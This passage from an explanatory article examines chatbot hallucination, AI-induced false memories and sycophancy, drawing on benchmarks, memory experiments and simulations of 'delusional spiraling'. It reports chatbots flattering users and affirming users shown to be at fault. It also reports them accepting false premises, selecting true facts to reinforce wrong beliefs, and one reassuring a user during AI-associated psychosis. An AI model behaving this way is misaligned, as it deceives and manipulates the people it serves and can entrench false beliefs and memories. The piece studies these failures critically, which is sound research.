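| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and just over two-thirds of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. In most of the errors that remained, the model gave two answers that it classed as consistent, and the one it kept was wrong. In a small example from the 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. Two runs could easily agree on 2, even though the word has one D.

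### How often current models err

The strongest models of late 2026 still get hard factual questions wrong, though much less often than earlier models did. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. Its net score goes up for each right answer, goes down equally for each wrong one, and does not change when a model declines to answer. The score ranges from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

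Around the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test a year earlier, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so models have probably improved by more than the difference in scores.

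The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. This is easy to confuse with the share of its answers that are false. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Combined with its net score, this means it got about 59% of all questions right and about 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or declined on the rest. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but subtracting its net score of 46 shows that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

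Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. A model can keep its hallucination rate low by often declining to answer, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the user. For a lawyer preparing a brief, a missing case is usually less damaging than an invented one.

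None of these percentages gives the chance that an everyday answer is wrong. Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions, and most people ask easier ones. The questions also test what a model can recall, so a chatbot that searches the web may do better.

Artificial Analysis runs a separate test of legal work that is closer to what a law firm needs. Its 120 tasks come from the legal AI company Harvey and cover 24 areas of practice. Grading includes checking each finished document against the task's source material, and a document that meets every other requirement but contains a serious hallucination gets no credit. The rule is strict but sensible, because a single invented case can discredit an otherwise sound brief.

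### Where the check fails

Osler observes that people readily trust a false output that appears beside accurate ones. Spot checks often miss such errors. If one of an answer's twenty claims is false, a reader who checks five at random has a one-in-four chance of finding it. A sensible reader would start with names, dates, quotations and references, because these are specific enough to look up and damaging if wrong. Even checking every claim the chatbot made would not catch a false premise that the user supplied, such as the Swiss inheritance, or a one-sided selection of true facts.

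Sometimes there is no source to consult. Kalai and colleagues give obituaries and the notes of town meetings as places where a fact may appear only once. Their theory predicts that models will often get such facts wrong, and a checker will struggle too because there may be no second record. If a person has never made their birthday public, asking a chatbot for it repeatedly may show that it is guessing, but cannot reveal the date. The answer is then unverified, which doesn't mean it is false.

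Many errors survive because nobody checks for them. Willison (2025) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to partially refund the Australian government for a $440,000 report that contained several errors. Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce it. Courts have seen so much invented material since *Mata* that there is now a database of AI hallucination cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School, called it a scandal that these tools had "betrayed" so many people representing themselves. These people have no colleague to read a filing before the judge does. Outside the courts, at least 46% of Americans use AI tools to look for information, according to a 2025 survey that Shao cites, and no opposing lawyer will check most of what they read.

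## Checking whether a chatbot's error has become a memory

Anyone who suspects the first form of hallucinating with AI has to find the false statement in the chatbot's reply and also find out what the user now remembers. A chat log provides only some evidence of that memory.

### How a wrong detail becomes a recollection

The error in Osler's interview with Nautilus, Tate Modern instead of Tate Britain, is small and believable because both are art museums in London. Her paper and research on memory suggest how an error like this could become part of her own memory of the day.

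The chatbot first has to keep something from earlier conversations. Osler told the interviewer that she could ask Claude which gallery they had been discussing the week before. In a passage Osler quotes, OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT's memory feature that new conversations "build upon what it already knows about you". The chatbot can name the wrong gallery because the system saved a faulty note, or because the model garbled a correct note in its reply.

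Faulty notes cause the most trouble when they are plausible. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI agent kept written notes on users' past conversations, some of which the researchers had corrupted. When they mixed in random text from *Moby-Dick*, the agent recognised it. In one run its memory held 112 notes marking material as corrupted and nothing from the novel. When a rewriting step introduced plausible wrong details instead, these went into memory as fact and the agent answered from them. A swapped Tate is this kind of error. If it is in the saved notes, the chatbot will probably repeat it whenever the user asks. Repeating the question exposed DeepSeek's guesses about a birthday, but it probably would not expose a saved error like this.

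Next, Osler asks the chatbot about last week and gets a reply that is mostly right about the day, the friend she went with and the exhibition. The gallery is wrong, but she can confirm the details around it, which makes the error easy to accept. A generated photo, like the one she imagined for LLM-Otto, could show her what the visit looked like. People also rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and they can add things they learned afterwards. BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* explains that the mind records where a memory came from as a separate piece of information, which can fade while the rest remains. A month later, Osler might picture herself in Tate Modern without realising that the detail came from a chatbot.

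### Chatbots that mislead on purpose

Psychologists have studied the human part of this process since the 1970s. They use the term "misinformation effect" for when wrong information that arrives after an event changes what people report about it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with a modern chatbot. The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. After a game of Pac-Man, three groups of 50 answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of them misleading. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off the car, though they had come on foot.

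The first group filled in an online form, the second answered a scripted chatbot, and the third answered GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to confirm the false details and sometimes elaborate on them. A control group of 50 skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and 194 of them took it again about a week later. The table shows the average number of false memories out of five.

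| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 with confirming feedback | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The paper's figure of 36.4% comes from the 1.82 and is the share of misleading items that became false memories, not the share of people who formed one. On the first day, questioning by GPT-4 produced more than three times as many false memories as no questioning. After a week the ratio was down to 1.8 because the control group had more false memories than before, perhaps from reading about the false details in the first test.

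The scripted chatbot was not clearly more harmful than the online form, so the chat format probably added little, and GPT-4's feedback seems to have caused the extra harm. One participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo. GPT-4 replied that this did not match the records, and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake about a gallery doesn't put this kind of pressure on the user.

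Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, came closer to everyday use by hiding errors among accurate points. They had 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Two groups then read an AI summary of the article and two discussed it with GPT-4o. In each pair, only one group's version had false points mixed in. A fifth group did neither. All five groups then said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

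People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The researchers write in their abstract that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* that this increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

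A person's confidence is little help in spotting a false memory. Chan and colleagues report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the GPT-4 interview as in the control group. But their scale gives every false memory at least one point, and the control group averaged 0.475, so that average must include zeros from people who had no false memories. In the article experiment, according to Hedrih, the people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in what they recalled.

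Neither experiment included a human interviewer for comparison, so the MIT Media Lab, which ran them, goes too far in describing the results as evidence of an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". Chan and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study in which a social robot that supplied false information influenced people's memories about as much as a human did.

People in such tests may repeat a detail because they think it is the expected answer, not because they remember it. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) examined this by repeating a classic experiment from 1978. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and later read statements from supposed witnesses, some of which mentioned the wrong traffic sign. Misled participants picked the right sign less often than the others. In a second version,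 participants chose from four answers instead of two and bet points on how confident they were, which gave them a reason to report what they remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear. The MIT experiments had no such bets, so their counts of false memories are probably somewhat too high.

### Edited pictures and invented events

Osler's suggestion about generated photos has some experimental support. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photos. After a short game, four groups of 50 each saw a different second set. For two of the groups, the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the photos, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. They then asked everyone what had been in the originals. People who saw the unedited photos again had an average of 2.27 false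 memories about those 12 photos. The average was 2.84 for people who saw AI-generated videos of the unedited photos, 3.77 for edited photos and 4.64 for videos of edited photos.

The control group's 2.27 shows that people misremember pictures even without edits. Editing clearly matters, but turning a picture into a video may not, since the researchers report no significant difference in false memories between the last two groups. Every group saw a label saying that the second set was enhanced, and the edits still distorted people's memories, so a label is not enough protection. Without an unlabelled group for comparison, though, the experiment can't show whether labels help a little.

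All these experiments changed details of something people had really seen. To remember visiting a museum that doesn't exist, LLM-Otto would need a false memory of a whole event, and researchers disagree about how easily people form those. In the "Lost in the Mall" study, a quarter of participants reported a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as children, and 35% did in a 2023 replication. But a reanalysis of the replication found that none of its participants had formed a fully false memory, according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*. Many had described real events or expressed serious doubt about the invented details.

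A fake photo may be more persuasive. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a study in which half the participants developed at least a partial false memory after seeing a fake childhood photo, though it took three interviews with guided imagery exercises. The Tate error in Osler's example needs much less, because she did go to a gallery last week and only its name has to change in her memory.

None of these experiments tested people who relied on a chatbot to remember their own lives. The researchers planted the errors on purpose, people saw them for only minutes, and the events were a video, an article or a set of strangers' photos. The experiments therefore can't show how often an ordinary mistake by a chatbot with a memory feature becomes a false memory. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect repeated exposure to strengthen the effect, and daily use would provide that. But people probably know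 their own week better than a photo they saw for five seconds. More accurate models would introduce fewer errors, but nothing in these results suggests that users would better resist the ones that remain.

*Conversations over Clicks* (2025) describes an error that nobody planted. A researcher kept a journal while using a chatbot to look for information and accepted an answer that was close but wrong. The mistake persisted and spread through the journal. Looking back, the researcher could recall subtle hints of the truth. This is a single case, and it concerns a piece of knowledge, not the memory of an event. But it shows that a diary entry written after reading a chatbot's reply can contain the chatbot's mistake.

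### Comparing the memory with an earlier record

The way to test for the first form is to compare what the person remembers with a record that dates from before the chatbot's reply. In the Tate example, Osler could do this in three steps:

1. Before reopening the chat, she writes down what she remembers of the visit, and separates what she can picture from what she only believes happened.
2. She looks for a record from before the reply, such as a ticket, a card payment or a message to a friend.
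3. She searches the chat history for the first mention of "Tate Modern" and notes who wrote it.

If she remembers visiting Tate Modern but her ticket is for Tate Britain, the chatbot probably supplied the error if the wrong name first appears in one of its replies. If she typed the wrong name first, she made the mistake herself and the chatbot at most reinforced it, which is closer to "hallucinating with AI". The first step also matters, because someone who believes the chatbot but can't picture any of the visit may have a false belief without a false memory.

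Her own first message about the visit is also an early record, if she wrote it before the chatbot mentioned a gallery. She should read the message itself rather than ask the chatbot what she said, because asking would repeat the step that may have caused the error.

The order of events is good evidence but not proof. In the robbery experiment, the control group averaged about one false memory out of five after a week, though nobody had asked them the misleading questions. People also mix up galleries with similar names, so Osler might have made the same mistake without a chatbot.

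Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested a check of this kind in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memory of the incident. The researchers tried two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching police body-camera footage. They call both "largely effective" in the journal abstract but describe the protection as only "partial" in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). The footage is the closest equivalent to Osler's ticket because it does not depend on the report. But the researchers supplied the footage, whereas Osler would have to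 suspect a mistake before looking for a ticket.

A chatbot can even help create the early record. In Dando and Adam's (2025) *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, mock witnesses remembered an event better in a later interview if they had first given a chatbot a brief account of it. Unlike GPT-4 in the robbery experiment, which endorsed false accounts, this chatbot collected people's own. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary can likewise write down what happened before asking any questions about it.

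This is harder to check than a public fact, because no reference work lists where Osler spent an afternoon and a stranger would need her permission to read her messages. Her own memory would normally settle the matter, but it is what she is trying to check. Thinking harder may not help either, because the wrong detail may have overwritten the original memory or blocked access to it. A third experiment by Wiechert and colleagues favours this explanation, though they warn that the order in which people saw the material might also account for the result.

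Photos may also be less reliable than they look, because phone cameras can now remove unwanted elements or combine several shots into one. A dated ticket doesn't have that problem, so if Osler kept hers, she could quickly check which Tate she visited. If she has no ticket, payment record or message from that day, she may have no way to tell.

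## Why checking each answer misses a belief built together

A ticket can show which Tate gallery Osler visited. But when a user asks a chatbot about a Swiss inheritance that doesn't exist, a fact-checker could look up each claim in the reply and find them all accurate. The false belief can survive that check if it concerns the user's private life, which neither the chatbot nor the checker can see, or if the replies leave out true facts that count against it.

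### The chatbot starts from the user's account

Osler argues, at the end of her paper and in her interview with Nautilus, that a chatbot doesn't share the user's everyday life. When users talk about their private lives, it has little to go on except what they have told it, so it starts from their account and builds on it.

In the interview, Osler gives the example of telling Claude that she is nervous about a presentation tomorrow. A chatbot can check what the capital of France is, but Claude has no way to check whether she has a presentation. She would not want to use a chatbot that responded to every personal remark by asking whether she was sure or had looked at her calendar. She argues that a chatbot has to take some of what she says at face value to be useful at all.

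Osler gives two reasons why such accounts are hard to check. Much of daily life leaves no electronic record, and what people say about their lives is "often interpretative rather than factual". If Claude had access to the user's calendar, it could confirm that she had a presentation, but not that she was nervous. If she added that her colleagues wanted her to fail, even a full recording of the office might not settle it, because two honest people could watch it and disagree about what the colleagues meant. Better records would therefore help with the first problem but not much with the second.

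A friend also has to rely on what Osler says about her day. But friends have their own connection to the world, as she told Nautilus, and may have met the colleagues. With a chatbot, she is always at the centre of the conversation. Her "deeper worry", she says in the University of Exeter's press release, is that chatbots lack the experience of living among people that they would need to judge when to go along with a user and when to push back.

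Osler argues all this but did not measure how often chatbots, or people reading chat logs, detect a false personal account. She says she can't see how anyone would design a failsafe, but this is her judgement about feasibility and doesn't come from trying to design one.

Her argument also leaves room for a partial check. A chatbot that cannot verify a story may still be able to detect contradictions in it. If a user writes on Monday that her presentation is cancelled and on Tuesday that she is nervous about giving it, a chatbot with a memory feature has both statements to compare. But a delusion can be consistent, and this check would not catch one that is.

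### False premises that a model could correct

When the user's mistake is about a public matter, a model often has the information to correct it. Researchers test whether it does by putting a false claim into a question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge that others had already checked. They turned each claim into five queries, ranging from a neutral question that assumed nothing to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim.

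They tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with "reasoning" switched on, so that each model generated intermediate text before its answer. Depending on the model, the replies failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, or 37% to 70% with the strongest wording. Part of that rise may come from models following an instruction to write in support of something, which isn't quite the same as endorsing it. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

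A newer test, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), gave seven models, including GPT-5.5, false statements from exam questions in five languages. Some prompts asked outright whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the same statement while asking for search terms or academic papers. Most of the models pushed back less often when the falsehood was only mentioned in passing. In those requests, 65.3% of replies contained some pushback. In 29.4% of replies, the pushback was mixed with affirmation, which usually came first, and a study with 300 people suggests that such replies may fail to correct anyone.

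The request about the inheritance also took its premise for granted. When a premise can be checked against public sources, though, a fact-checker who checks the user's messages as well as the chatbot's can catch an error the model didn't challenge. If a student asks for reading on why sunspots increase every hundred years, anyone can look up the sunspot cycle.

### When the premise is private

Legal advice is a good test of what happens when a model can't check the user's premise, because a lawyer's client also tells a one-sided story that the lawyer can't verify on the spot. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated legal consultations, found that models tend to adopt the client's account and interests as the premise of their analysis. They then use legal knowledge to support that account, and the paper calls the result "professionally packaged error".

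The test can detect this because it includes the court's record of each case. The warning sign is a memo that covers the client's facts well but does not correct the disputed ones. According to the paper, without the court record nobody could tell whether the model had examined the client's story or merely turned it into legal support. People who ask a chatbot about a family quarrel rarely have such a record to check its answers against.

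Some one-sided stories do contain evidence against the person telling them. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used cases in which readers had found the writer clearly at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash still affirmed the writer's position 67.5% of the time, and giving it a profile of the user raised that risk by 19.5%. The readers had only the writer's account, so the model could in principle have reached the same verdict. Osler's point about missing information therefore doesn't explain these failures, and sycophancy is a better explanation.

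In other cases, a checker can't tell whether an answer is true or false. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) looked at how versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini responded to ambiguous social situations. In 63 of 72 replies, the model used cautious words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still based its advice on a single reading of what the other person meant. The sample is small, but it shows why checking each claim doesn't work here. The reading can't be shown to be false, and a reply that only says "maybe" contains no firm claim to refute. A user may still come away with only one of several possible explanations.

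Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to grade this kind of agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They note that agreeing with a user is often right, so they count only agreement where the reply should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. Their test, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages from invented users. It labels personal experiences that outsiders can't verify as "unverifiable", and the researchers marked these claims in advance as either "grounded" or "distorted". They could do this because they had generated the messages themselves, whereas someone reading a real chat log has no such labels to check against.

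The researchers also tested how models respond when they have more of the user's own account to work from. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so personal content seems to matter more than length. Memory features supply this kind of content. But the users and their profiles were synthetic, and the test measured how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often the problem occurs in everyday use.

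### True replies that mislead by selection

A set of true statements can also mislead because of what it leaves out. Osler describes how Apple Photos combines family Christmas pictures from different years into a video with sentimental music. Every photo is genuine, but if the software leaves out pictures that show tension, or if nobody took any, the video suggests that the family has always got on well.

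Chatbots can be selective in a similar way. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two models had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning behind them. They found that in 43% of the replies, the model had presented supporting information selectively, omitted contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. The models fabricated evidence outright much less often, in about 12%. A fact-checker who looks for invented evidence would catch the fabrications and some of the misrepresentations, but not the omissions.

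Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give an example of how this misleads someone who reasons well. A player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule behind them. The rule is that all three numbers are even, but the player guesses that they go up by two. A chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess offers 8, 10, 12. A checker would pass this answer because it follows the real rule, but it also fits the player's guess. The player becomes more confident in the wrong rule without having learned anything that could distinguish it from the real one.

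Batista and Griffiths also prove that when each new piece of evidence comes from the user's own hypothesis, belief averaged over all the hypotheses users might hold is exactly the same after the evidence as before. The users as a group get no closer to the truth, yet each grows more confident in their first guess. Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, but the proof requires only that users mistake evidence chosen to suit them for an independent sample, not that they have any human bias.

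### A simulated conversation, round by round

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a similar process over many rounds. Their user is an "ideal Bayesian", which means that she changes her confidence by exactly the amount the evidence justifies, given what she assumes about its source. She wants to know the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

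1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she voices that view and a 30% chance that she voices the opposite one.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. In the paper's example, these are the day's headlines.
3. The bot chooses what to report to her.
4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

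Suppose she says she has doubts about the flu shot. One headline reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial bot picks one of the two at random. A sycophantic bot picks whatever will most increase her confidence in the view she just expressed. If it can make things up, it might report the allergic reaction or falsely claim that the study found a link. A factual sycophant, which can only report true things, reports the allergic reaction, and a checker would confirm that it happened.

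The sycophancy rate, written π, is the chance that the bot gives a sycophantic reply in any given round. The bot is always impartial at π = 0 and always sycophantic at π = 1. It only validates what the user has just said and doesn't try to convince her of anything in particular.

In the simulations, the user starts at 50% confidence. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the falsehood. If the falsehood were true, these chances would be reversed. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user reached at least 99% confidence in the falsehood, which they call a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

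With an impartial bot, this almost never happened. With a sycophant that could invent facts, it happened more often at every π above zero, including 0.1. At π = 1, it happened in half of the conversations, and the other half ended in a true belief, because a bot that always invents support passes on no information about the world.

To separate sycophancy from plain error, the researchers added a bot that makes random claims instead of flattering ones. This bot also produced spirals, but fewer than the inventing sycophant at every π above zero. Random errors don't depend on what the user has just said, so they don't build on each other. The factual sycophant produced fewer spirals than either of these bots but more than the impartial bot, and its rate rose with π.

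Chandra and colleagues suggest a π of 50% to 70% for real models, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a switch from a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed in only 14.7%. The estimate is loose because neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects facts to please someone.

### How true statements carry her past 99%

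The arithmetic below is worked out from the paper's settings but does not appear in the paper, which reports simulation results. It applies to an unwarned user, who assumes the bot is impartial, and a factual bot that is always sycophantic (π = 1).

A fact that supports the falsehood has a probability of 3/5 if the falsehood is true and 2/5 if it is not. Each supporting fact multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5, and each fact against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, her confidence in it reaches 98.9% once she has seen 11 more facts for it than against it. With 12 more, her odds are about 130 to 1, which is more than 99%.

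If she voices the falsehood, the bot can give her a supporting fact when at least one of its two facts supports the falsehood. The chance of this is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, compared with 40% for an impartial bot. If she voices the truth, she hears a fact for the falsehood only when both facts support the falsehood, and the chance of this is 0.4² = 16%.

Let *p* be her confidence in the falsehood, which is also the chance that she voices it. Counting each fact as one step, her average movement towards the falsehood in a round is

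*p*(0.64 − 0.36) − (1 − *p*)(0.84 − 0.16) = 0.96*p* − 0.68.

This is zero when *p* is about 71%. Below that point, the facts move her towards the truth on average, and above it they move her further away. With an impartial bot, the average is always 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the facts move her towards the truth on average however confident she is.

| Net facts for the falsehood | Her confidence in it | Average step, factual sycophant | Average step, impartial bot |
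|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 69% | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 77% | +0.06 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 92% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 11 | 98.9% | +0.27 | −0.20 |

At the start, the two bots have the same average effect, but a short run of bad luck changes the outcome. Three facts in a row for the falsehood raise her belief in it to 77%. From there, the sycophant's true statements tend to raise it further, while the impartial bot's would tend to lower it. Most users never reach that point. If someone already leans towards the truth, the sycophant moves them to it faster than the impartial bot would.

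The table shows the chance, under the same settings, that an unwarned user ends up 99% confident in the falsehood. It compares the impartial bot with the other three at π = 1. Chandra and colleagues report the figure for the inventing sycophant, and the others are calculated.

| Bot | What it reports | Users who reach 99% confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | One of two true facts, at random | Under 1% |
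| Factual sycophant | A true fact that suits her, if there is one | About 15% |
| Random error | A random claim, true or false | About 23% |
| Inventing sycophant | Whatever suits her, true or false | About 50% |

The random-error bot misleads more users than the factual sycophant, but it is far easier to catch. Half of its claims are false, so someone who checked any five of them would find at least one false one 97% of the time. Someone who checked all 100 of the factual sycophant's claims would find no false ones.

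These users all started undecided. In the second form of hallucinating with AI, the user arrives with the false belief, and the model's results are much worse. A user who starts at 88% confidence in it, the equivalent of five net facts, reaches 99% in about 80% of conversations with the factual sycophant, compared with about 6% with an impartial bot.

### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has heard that chatbots can be sycophantic. She understands how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but she doesn't know how often this one is sycophantic. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and in each round she updates her views of both the bot and the question.

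The warning made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy but did not eliminate them. With a sycophant that can invent facts, the warned user was still significantly worse off than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the danger fell, because the bot flattered so often that the user noticed. She then discounted what it reported, and her confidence stayed close to 50%.

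The factual sycophant misled the warned user more than the inventing one did, and it kept causing more spirals as π rose. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when the bot selects facts than when it makes them up. The settings support this explanation. When a user voices the falsehood, a bot that always invents support agrees with her every time, which soon looks suspicious. A factual sycophant can support her only 64% of the time, which is closer to the 40% she would expect from an honest source. It seems impartial because it sometimes has no facts that support her.

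If she were certain that the bot was a factual sycophant with π = 1, she could correct for it. A fact that supported the falsehood she had just voiced should then multiply her odds by 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.3, instead of 1.5. A fact against it would mean that the bot had no supporting fact to offer, so she should count it as two facts and divide her odds by 2.25. The same approach is reasonable with any flatterer, though few people could apply it that precisely.

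A perfect reasoner who knows the trick can still fall for it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who decides what evidence to look for can raise the conviction rate even if the judge completely understands the strategy. The judge still has to decide on the evidence presented, and sometimes that evidence points the wrong way.

If a reasoner with a correct model of the bot starts at even odds, probability theory limits her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood to at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π that she considered possible. That is far below the 15% and 50% for unwarned users. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who noted that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. This is true of real rates, but multiplying a simulated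 rate by the number of people who use chatbots doesn't give a sound estimate of how many would be affected.

### What the simulation leaves out

Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers but describe the choice as arbitrary. They report that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern. The 71% tipping point therefore depends on these settings, and a clinician or a parent couldn't use it as a threshold to look for. With more than two facts to choose from in each round, the bot would more often find one that suited the user, and the tipping point would be lower.

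The question has only two possible answers, and every fact carries the same weight. A belief like Torres's fits that format poorly because it gained new elements as the conversation went on. The bot in the model can raise or lower the user's confidence in a claim, but it can't add a "Chosen One" to the story. It also doesn't offer companionship, which Osler considers half of what makes chatbots seductive.

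The simulated user also talks to no one else, reads no news and never stops using the chatbot. In the arithmetic above, an ordinary source of facts moves her back by an average of 0.2 steps a round, so even occasional contact with one would raise the confidence at which she starts to drift away. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours and withdraws from friends is closer to the simulated user than someone who asks it a question now and then.

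Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is fair for reasoning from the bot's replies alone, but the unwarned user is ideal only in a narrow sense, because she starts from a false assumption about the bot and never questions it. Real people may reason worse than she does, but they may also be more stubborn, more suspicious or less interested, any of which could protect them. The simulation shows that a conversation with no false replies can produce a confident false belief, but only studies of people can measure how often this happens to them.

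## Why the user often does not notice

The simulated user who knew about sycophancy was still misled some of the time, even though she relied only on calculation. Real users also have a social reason to believe a chatbot that agrees with them because, as Osler argues, people rely partly on one another to tell what is real.

### Agreement as a reality check

People check what they perceive by asking others. When Osler hears an annoying ringing, she asks her partner whether they hear it too. If they do, the noise comes from outside, and if they don't, her tinnitus may be getting worse. In another of her examples, someone says they can't see the mug in front of her, so she would have to doubt either her own eyes or whether the two of them could understand each other. People do the same with events that are harder to verify. Someone who has argued with a colleague may tell a friend about it partly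 to find out whether their reading of the argument is right.

The partner's answer about the ringing is useful because the partner can listen for it and might say no. In a text chat, a chatbot has only the user's description. If it replies that constant ringing must be exhausting, it accepts the noise as real without being able to hear it. The reply repeats the user's account, but it can feel like a second opinion. Osler suggests the written record may add to this, because a user can point to it as proof that someone else agreed. She told the University of Exeter that this social validation makes false beliefs feel "shared with another, and thereby more real".

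Nautilus describes the first case of AI-associated psychosis reported in a peer-reviewed journal. While talking to ChatGPT, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital avatar that she could unlock. One of ChatGPT's replies read, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." A friend who told her she wasn't crazy might be drawing on years of knowing her. We can't tell from the case how much the reply contributed to her illness, but ChatGPT gave her the sort of reassurance that people normally seek from someone who knows them.

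Osler accepts that chatbots share some common ground with their users, because their training data comes from people. That common ground helps a chatbot answer whether mugs usually have handles, but not a question about the mug on her desk.

### Cults and conspiracy groups

People can also confirm each other's delusions, and Osler compares chatbots with cults and communities of conspiracy theorists. In her paper, she mainly stresses that chatbots are more convenient. Someone with a strange belief has to look for a group that shares it, while a chatbot is always available and already tends to agree. She told Nautilus that she carries Claude in her pocket, but not a cult "tailored to agree with me".

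Her second reason, in the same interview, is that cult members, like friends, keep "their own real connection to the world" even when they reinforce a distorted belief. A cult member may see a prophecy fail and start to have doubts, or hear something from a relative that doesn't fit the belief. A chatbot has no life outside the conversation, so neither can happen to it. Nielsen and Osler add that a cult is at least a genuine community, whereas a user and a chatbot come closer to forming a "self-world".

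This difference doesn't make chatbots more dangerous than cults. Cults often cut their members off from outsiders, which weakens the connection Osler has in mind. Leaving a cult can also mean losing friends and family, while most people can close an app and lose much less. According to the interview's headline, readers are more likely to develop "AI-psychosis" than to join a cult, but the interview gives no figures for either.

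### Experiments on real users

Four research teams have tested how people respond to flattering chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues) studied conversations about politics. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave beginners a programming task. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people discuss public policy or write emails.

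| Study | People | Did they recognise the flattery? | Did they trust it more? | Did they grow surer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | Many called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" | Yes, by 6–9% | Yes |
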